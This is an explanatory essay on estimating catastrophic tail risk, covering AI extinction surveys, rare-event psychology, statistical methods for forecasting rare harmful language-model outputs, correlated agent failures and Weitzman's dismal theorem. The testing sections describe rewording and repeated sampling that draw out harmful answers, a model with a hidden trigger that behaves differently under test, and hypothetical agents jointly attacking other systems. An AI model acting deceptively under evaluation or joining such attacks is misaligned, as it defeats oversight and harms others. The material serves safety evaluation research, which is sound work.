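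AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the survey went to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and about a tenth replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. On the same question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

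The median doubled from 5 to 10, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump this far when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. Only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 or above, so the median could easily fall back to 5.

The low response rate is a bigger worry. If people who fear AI are more likely to respond, the survey overstates researchers' fear, though the error could also go the other way. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the probability of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry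 more about something more likely and more immediate.

Some experts decline to give a number, so an average of the estimates leaves them out, although they may be the best calibrated. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate.

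"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. They judged that, if present practice continues, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, they put only five above 10 per cent. Losses above $100 billion are far more common than disasters with a million deaths, so an expert thinking of money could reasonably give 10 per cent while one thinking of deaths would give far less.

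Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. This agreement adds almost nothing to the human surveys. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written. Organisers who replace a panel of experts with language models to save money may therefore learn little more than they would from one expert.

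### When it comes and how much harm it does

People often confuse forecasts of when AI will reach some ability with forecasts of harm. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers put even odds on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

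The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date depends on both how likely very powerful AI is to arrive by then and how dangerous it would be. Suppose someone expects a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if very powerful AI arrives, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040. Ignoring other causes of catastrophe and any delay after arrival, the chance of catastrophe by 2040 is 5 per cent. If faster progress raises the chance of arrival by 2040 to 90 per cent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 9 per cent, even though this person considers the technology no more dangerous than before. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so answers to it don't show this effect of timing.

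Prominent estimates from individuals are hard to compare for the same reason. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, which is at least 1 per cent a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 per cent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years, or about 33 per cent a year, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

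The Forecasting Research Institute has since run panels of both kinds. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel mostly tracks progress and adoption. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, compared with a median of 10 per cent among the public, but no conclusion about catastrophe can be drawn from these forecasts.

In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but a model from OpenAI had already done it by April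 2025. The 1.5 per cent figure was therefore their estimate for conditions that already existed, though nobody can yet tell whether it is right.

### Events missing from the list

All these methods start from a question about an event, so they only cover events that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central weakness of risk analysis for frontier AI. The expected yearly loss is the sum of λ × ξ over every kind of event, where λ is the event's yearly frequency and ξ is its average loss. Leaving an event off the list has the same effect as setting its λ to zero.

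Suppose an analyst lists three kinds of accident, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss is $0.3 billion a year. If a fourth kind, which nobody has imagined, has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $1 trillion, the true expected loss is $1.3 billion a year. More careful estimates for the three known kinds would not reveal the missing $1 billion.

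Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list of imagined catastrophes by a process they call dark speculation. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and which actions might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with what is known from real events, publish the result and begin another story.

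American insurers have already estimated their losses from a kind of terrorist attack that has never happened. In one official exercise, they had to consider a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate only their losses, not the probability of the attack, which is harder to estimate.

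A very detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner on a particular morning is practically zero, but an insurer needs the chance of any similar attack in any city. Underwriters therefore have to decide how wide a class of events each scenario represents. Two underwriters who disagree only about this could give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

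The proposal's mathematical model also assumes that the average loss is finite. Several historical records suggest a power law with α of 1 or less, whose average is infinite unless the harm is capped, so an analyst would first need to set an upper limit. If new stories keep adding large losses, the list is far from complete. But they may stop doing so only because the writers have run out of ideas, so no number of rounds can establish how much remains unimagined.

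Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. This is sensible, because people who have spent weeks making a disaster believable are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

### Neglect and exaggeration

Psychologists have found that people can give rare events either too much weight or too little. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. Nearly two-thirds took the certain loss when they read a description of the odds, but fewer than a third did when they had to learn the odds by trying each option as often as they liked. Most of them tried each option only a handful of times, and someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. Small samples often miss rare events, which is why these people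 neglected the large loss and why a short record understates a fat tail.

Experts are also often overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to take an expert's estimate of "one in a million" at face value, even before considering the chance that the argument behind it contains an error.

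Vivid detail pushes estimates up. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. An invasion followed by a breakdown can't be more likely than a breakdown, since it is one way for a breakdown to happen. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and breakdown together, and 0.14 per cent for a breakdown with no cause specified.

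Splitting an event into parts can also raise people's estimates of its probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people put the share of deaths from unnatural causes at 32 per cent when asked about them as a whole. When asked separately about accidents, murder and other unnatural causes, their answers added up to 53 per cent. The true share was about 8 per cent. Dark speculation would produce a long list of AI disasters, each with its own probability, and the total could be too high for the same reason.

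Careless answers also distort the mean more when the probability being estimated is near zero, because there is little room to err downwards. If everyone in a survey believes that the chance is one in a million, but one person in fifty misreads the question and writes 50 per cent, the mean will be about 1 per cent. The median will still be one in a million, so it is worth reporting alongside the mean.

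People seem to neglect rare disasters when they judge from experience, and to exaggerate them when they judge from a story or on a percentage scale. Nobody has experienced human extinction from AI, so surveys about it are more prone to exaggeration than to neglect. The 600,000-fold effect of wording on the public's answers suggests that the exaggeration can be very large. But it can't explain the whole estimate, because the superforecasters had every incentive to avoid these mistakes and usually expect little change, and their median for extinction from AI was still about 1 in 260.

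## Testing AI systems for rare harmful behaviour

Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same query can draw a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. Suppose that a model has a one in a million chance, p, of answering any given query harmfully. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is

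1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million on average, the chance of seeing at least one in a thousand tests is 0.1 per cent, so testers will almost certainly see nothing wrong. At a million queries a day, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any particular day is 63 per cent.

Unlike people who study wars or epidemics, testers can run the same system again as often as their budget allows. But by the 3/n limit, they would need three million harmless answers in a row to conclude that p is below one in a million, and a person or a program has to check every answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities from far fewer tests.

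### Outputs that testers never see

Companies usually use a red team, people or programs that act as attackers, to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They then train the model until those inputs no longer work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024, points out that this fails when the dangerous inputs are too rare for the red team to find any. Millions of users may still come across one, and attackers may search harder than the red team did.

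The center proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating how likely that process is to produce one that causes a catastrophe, even if it never has. An analyst would make this estimate by studying the model's internal workings. Suppose that a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and that each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling.

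This multiplication fails in the same way as the one for the backup generators. If the 20 features always switch on together, the chance is 1 in 100. The center's own example is a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and then checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An analyst who doesn't notice that the two computations are the same will treat them as separate coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50 per cent.

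The center accepts that accurate estimates are probably infeasible in general, because the problem is at least as hard as many problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. It hopes for estimates good enough to detect a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately, since such a model would cause harm far more often than one that could do so only by accident.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested some early methods on very small language models with one to four layers. The methods estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice on an input drawn at random from a specified distribution. The tokens were chosen only for being rare, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected for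 having searched. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal states and extrapolated from it, which doesn't require finding any input that produces the token. The searching methods did better, and both kinds beat plain sampling.

That ranking depended on information that real testers wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, found by running the models on about 4 billion inputs for each distribution. For the rarest tokens, the searching methods often found no suitable input and, without the adjustment, gave an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

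Parulekar and Liu propose a method that, like a fault tree, breaks one very rare event into several more common ones. They begin with a large set of internal states, drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, and score each state by how close the target token is to being the top choice. They discard the states that score below a threshold, replace them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeat this with higher thresholds until the target token is the top choice. If a tenth of the states pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, even though no single step is rarer than one in ten.

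The estimate depends on which distribution is fitted. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning runs, a bell curve typically scored about five times worse than a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. Even with the Student-t, some estimates were far too low because the real tail had a different shape.

The best method also depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method performed best or tied. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method performed best because most of its errors were overestimates. A regulator enforcing a safety threshold might prefer overestimates, even though they would sometimes cause a safe model to fail.

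### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized commercial models from Anthropic, where most of them were employed. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a specified harmful behaviour. Testers can use this probability to rank queries that all seemed safe, because it measures how close each one came to producing the behaviour, while a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time.

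When a model receives more queries, the riskiest of them tends to be worse. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast how much worse:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
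4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)
5. Turn the score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the largest scores should follow if the line is straight. In terms of the generalised Pareto distribution, it assumes that ξ is zero for the scores. They made this assumption partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models with more training, and they offer no proof that it must hold.

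Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10^(−6). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method predicts that it will fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
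|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

A developer who tested a thousand of these queries once each would probably see no harmful answers, yet could forecast that a deployment a hundred times larger would include a query that produces one about once in a few thousand tries. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line, which is fitted to only ten points. The exponent here shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.125). If that power were a third smaller in magnitude, the probability in the last row would be 1 in 12,000, and if it were a third larger, 1 in 610.

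Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a log-normal fit, which uses all the test queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest. On average, the Gumbel-tail estimate for the riskiest query was wrong by 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal estimate by 2.4 (a factor of about 240). The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal.

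The Gumbel-tail method's typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved, probably because most of the extra queries were ordinary and gave little information about the tail.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings tested, the share was 72 per cent. If the 72 per cent figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

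Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence about each substance. Testers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, which takes little compute. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the chance of a harmful answer is higher, possibly much higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, but the probabilities were also much larger, which leaves less room for error.

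They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n different queries gets one answer. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Harmful behaviour that is unlikely on any single query can be almost certain to occur across many. If someone tries 500,000 queries once each, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 99.3 per cent. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the chance of at least one occurrence were wrong by a factor of about 20, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of about 330.

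The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the linear trend would hold that far, but they couldn't check because a billion queries would cost too much.

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

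In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' training. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. They used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

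| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when given a request once, but not when given it 10,000 times. An ordinary user won't repeat a request that often, but a determined attacker could, and so could many users together.

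The judge may have wrongly flagged some harmless answers. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63 per cent of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never said anything harmful. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than this, because an error rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce its 17.9 per cent. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on the other models' refusals, most of the 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B probably reflects harmful answers.

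Taking 10,000 samples for every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the original model produces answer x with probability p(x) and the altered one produces it with probability q(x), the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

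where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose only one answer is harmful, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 samples while the altered version gives it once in five. In 500 samples from the original, the chance of never seeing it is 95 per cent. In 500 samples from the altered version, it will appear about 100 times. Each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so 100 appearances give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500, which is the correct 0.0001. The standard error is about 9 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

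The actual reduction was much smaller. Angell and colleagues cut the number of samples needed to match plain sampling by only a factor of 10 to 20, because a model can word a harmful answer in many ways and the ratio p/q differs for each.

Suppose the original model gives each of two harmful answers once in 20,000 times, but the altered version gives the first once in five times and the second once in 2,000. In 500 samples from the altered version, there is a 78 per cent chance that the second answer never appears, and the estimate will then be about half the true value. If it appears once, the estimate will be about two and a half times the true value. The estimate is correct on average but usually too low and occasionally much too high, like the sample mean of a fat-tailed loss. To limit this problem, Angell and colleagues keep the altered model close to the original and use a small set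 of trial queries to choose the version with the lowest expected error.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which can't confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000. They also excluded queries for which plain sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't show whether these are right. The method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, which companies have for their own models but outside testers usually don't.

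Rewording requests without changing their meaning greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without adding any tricks. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 26 wordings would be about 1 per cent, or about 80,000 times the original figure. A test of only one wording would probably miss nearly all of this risk.

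Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test. They appear to have split the requests at random, which would mean that nearly every request in the larger group was a rewording of one they had already measured. The larger group was also only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

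### From test results to real harm

These methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but risk also depends on how much harm the behaviour does. The judge in Angell and colleagues' study scored how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, not the harm that would result from using it. Suppose that a model gives one harmful answer a day and the resulting damage follows a power law. Over a year, the most harmful answer would typically do about 500 times as much damage as the least harmful if the tail index α is 1, but only about 23 times as much if α is 2. Testing the model's answers could not show which value of α is correct, and records of AI losses are still too short to estimate it.

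All the forecasts assume that people will use the model as the testers did. Jones and colleagues say that they studied larger numbers of queries but not different kinds. Attackers look for whatever works, and users find new purposes for a model as it improves. Rewording alone can matter so much that a forecast from last year's queries could be wrong by several powers of ten even if the statistics are perfect.

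A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the testers never include that trigger, taking more samples won't reveal the behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center has some hope for testing because a deceptive model would sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real uses, and that it mistakes a test for real use once in 1,000 times. It would then misbehave in 1 test in 100,000, which is too rare for ordinary testing to find, but the methods above could find it. The discovery would be valuable, even though the rate in tests would understate the risk in real use by a factor of 1,000. The center admits that this approach fails if the model misbehaves only after an event that the testers cannot imitate,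 or if its harmful actions are too sophisticated for the testers' detector to recognise.

Long tasks are harder still. The experiments covered only single tokens, single answers and multiple-choice questions, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations by multiplying together the ratios p/q from every turn, though they haven't tried it. The product can quickly become unstable. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the product is almost 14,000 after 100 steps, so a few runs could dominate the estimate. Testers would also need a realistic simulation of the people and computer systems the agent deals with.

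### Agents that fail together

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong for AI agents. For example, a company might run 1,200 copies of one agent at the same time, and 700 of them might join an attack on another company's computers.

If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, an average of 1.2 would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. An attack by 700 agents means that either each agent was likely to join or something made them join together.

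Suppose that in one run out of 1,000, something leads 700 of the 1,200 agents to attack, and that in the other 999 runs none of them do. Each agent then has a chance of about 1 in 1,700 of attacking in any given run. The formula, which assumes independence, gives a 50 per cent chance per run that at least one agent attacks, but the true chance is 0.1 per cent. The average number of attackers per run is 0.7 in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in a rare large incident instead of spreading them over many small ones. A regulator who looked only at the chance of at least one failure would wrongly conclude that correlation had made the system safer.

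Correlation also makes a clean test much less informative. If 1,200 independent agents complete a run without incident, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on p at 0.25 per cent. If the agents always act alike, the run counts as a single trial, and the upper limit rises to 95 per cent.

Agents can fail together because they have something in common, like generators in the same flooded basement. Copies of one model, for example, will tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. When many copies misbehave while working on the same task, it may be hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Testing agents one at a time would not measure how they influence one another.

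If each agent that joins an attack brings in R others on average, an attack that starts with one agent will involve 1/(1 − R) agents on average, as long as R is below 1 and there are plenty of agents left to recruit. This is 2 agents if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If R is exactly 1, the sizes of attacks in a very large population follow a power law with α = 0.5. If R is above 1, a single agent can set off an attack that spreads to a large share of the population. A small change in how easily agents persuade each other can therefore make the distribution of attack sizes fat-tailed.

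### A model of sudden jumps

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a more general model of systems near a critical point. Let c be some property of an AI system or its surroundings that varies at random, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical level c*, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above that level it jumps to a different state, and the loss Y grows as a power k of the distance beyond c*. The chance of a loss greater than y is then

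P(Y > y) = P(c > c* + C y^(1/k)),

where C is a constant.

The tail of the loss therefore depends on the tail of c. If c has a power-law tail with index α, the loss has a power-law tail with index α/k. For example, k = 2 halves the index, which makes the tail much fatter. If c follows a bell curve, the loss has no power-law tail, and if c has an upper limit, so does the loss.

Perrier goes further in his main theorem, claiming that for very large losses the extra distance beyond c* shrinks to zero, so the chance of an extreme loss is practically the same as the chance of crossing c* at all. But in his derivation that distance is C y^(1/k), which grows with y. The fat tail comes from the additional assumption that c can take extreme values.

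Perrier also considers a version of the model that produces a fat tail without that assumption, in which the jump is largest just beyond c* and shrinks further away. If the loss falls off as (c − c*)^(−k), a loss greater than y occurs only when c lands in a narrow band above c* whose width is proportional to y^(−1/k). The loss then has a power-law tail with α = 1/k, even if c follows a bell curve. But in this version, barely crossing the critical level does more harm than going far beyond it, which is hard to believe of AI.

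Perrier does not say what c would be in a real AI system and has not fitted the model to any observations. Until someone identifies such a quantity and measures how it varies, the model gives a reason to suspect a fat tail but no value for α.

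## Arguments that catastrophic tails override cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a policy by its probability and adds up the results. If the probability distribution has a fat enough tail, the sum may have no finite value, or may depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has observed. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change could be such a case. Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should weigh costs against benefits when ruin is possible.

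### The dismal theorem

Weitzman started with climate sensitivity, the amount the world eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies the IPCC had cited and got roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C.

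He then allowed for the methane and carbon dioxide that thawing permafrost would release, using the formula 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedback and g is the feedback strength. A sensitivity of 7°C means g is 0.83. One study suggested that the extra releases add 0.067 to g, which raises the 7°C to 11.5°C and the 10°C to 22.6°C. The increase is large because g is already close to 1, where the formula goes to infinity. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude".

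Part of this tail has since shrunk. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) cites an IPCC estimate that puts a 90 per cent chance on 2 to 5°C. If 5 per cent of the probability lies above 5°C, the same permafrost correction raises that threshold to about 7°C instead of 11.5°C.

The second step is statistical. Estimating the spread of a bell curve from limited data produces a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail. Weitzman argued that almost any other starting distribution leads to a similar result. He applied this to the logarithm of future consumption, where consumption is what people have left to live on after climate damage.

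The third step concerns marginal utility, or how much an extra dollar matters, for someone who has almost nothing. In Weitzman's formula, marginal utility equals C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. He takes η to be about 2, so halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The amount society would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is proportional to the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

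Suppose the estimate rests on ten observations, so that the probability of a fall in log consumption is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the fall's size. Squaring the remaining share of consumption doubles the fall in log consumption, and so divides the probability by 2^10, or 1,024.

| Share of consumption left | Chance of a fall at least this deep (first row = 1) | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
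|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,024 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 95 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.1 billion | 10^16 | 9.3 million |

The product in the last column shrinks at first, then grows without limit, so the average is infinite. More data would make the chance fall faster and postpone the growth, but no finite amount would prevent it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Read literally, it implies that society should give up practically everything it has today to protect the future.

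The infinity comes from futures in which consumption is so low that they hardly make sense. With ten observations, the contributions start growing only when consumption falls below about 0.4 per cent of normal, a level at which most people would have starved. With 100 observations, they start growing only below about 10^(−22) of normal, which for the whole world economy is about a millionth of a cent a year.

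Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, below which people die and things cannot get worse. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. This value, λ, is measured in years of consumption and is about 100 for an individual, which means that a person would give up 1 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1 per cent of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. The exact theorem is that, however much data there is, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

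With the floor in place, society would pay a finite share of its consumption to remove a chance q of a catastrophe that ends all life. Weitzman's assumptions imply that this share is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

In his example, λ is 1,000 and q is 1 in 200, and the share is 83 per cent.

| Value of avoiding the catastrophe, λ | Share given up if its chance is 1 in 200 | Share given up if its chance is 1 in 20,000 |
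|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

The recommended share runs from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on two numbers that nobody can measure.

### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, was Weitzman's main critic. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption nears zero, we should pay that even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

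Nordhaus also replaced Weitzman's distribution with one in which 1/C has an ordinary power-law tail. The average of C^(−η), which is the moment of order η of 1/C, is then finite as long as η is below the tail index α. Under Weitzman's distribution it is infinite for every positive η, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which gives 1/C a tail fatter than any power law.

To estimate α, Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. For all falls above 15 per cent, α was about 4.2. He reasoned that even if α were 3, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

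The correct figure appears to be 3, because Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the probability density of C, but he estimated the exponent of the survival function of 1/C, which is larger by one. The evidence is also weaker for the largest falls, which matter most. For falls of more than 70 per cent, he found an α of only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. With η = 2, the average of C^(−η) is finite at that estimate but infinite one standard error below it. The disasters were also national, so a country could still trade with its neighbours and get aid from them. A global collapse could be worse because that help might not be available.

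Another way to remove the infinity is to put an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Nordhaus compared carbon dioxide and temperature over the 400,000 years recorded in an Antarctic ice core. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this comparison exaggerates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. He therefore treated the result as an upper limit and suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. He cited a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that a finite limit on this kind of uncertainty rules out the theorem's conclusion. However, carbon dioxide is now well above any level in that record, so the limit assumes that feedbacks will be no stronger in conditions the ice core doesn't cover.

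Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's averaging of the 22 studies. If one study estimates a quantity from 10 observations and another from 10,000, combining their data gives a margin of error about as small as the larger study's. Averaging their margins of error instead gives a margin about 16 times too wide. Weitzman replied that the climate studies used different models and methods, so they were not repeated samples of the same thing. He added that even a 2 per cent chance of more than 6.4°C would disturb him.

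The theorem also includes no policies, as Nordhaus points out. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, the harm it would do doesn't affect what we should do. An infinite value for the *first* guaranteed unit of consumption also doesn't imply an infinite value for every unit. If people could set aside 1 per cent of today's consumption so that it would survive any disaster, consumption could never fall below that level, and the next unit would be worth at most 10,000 times as much as one today.

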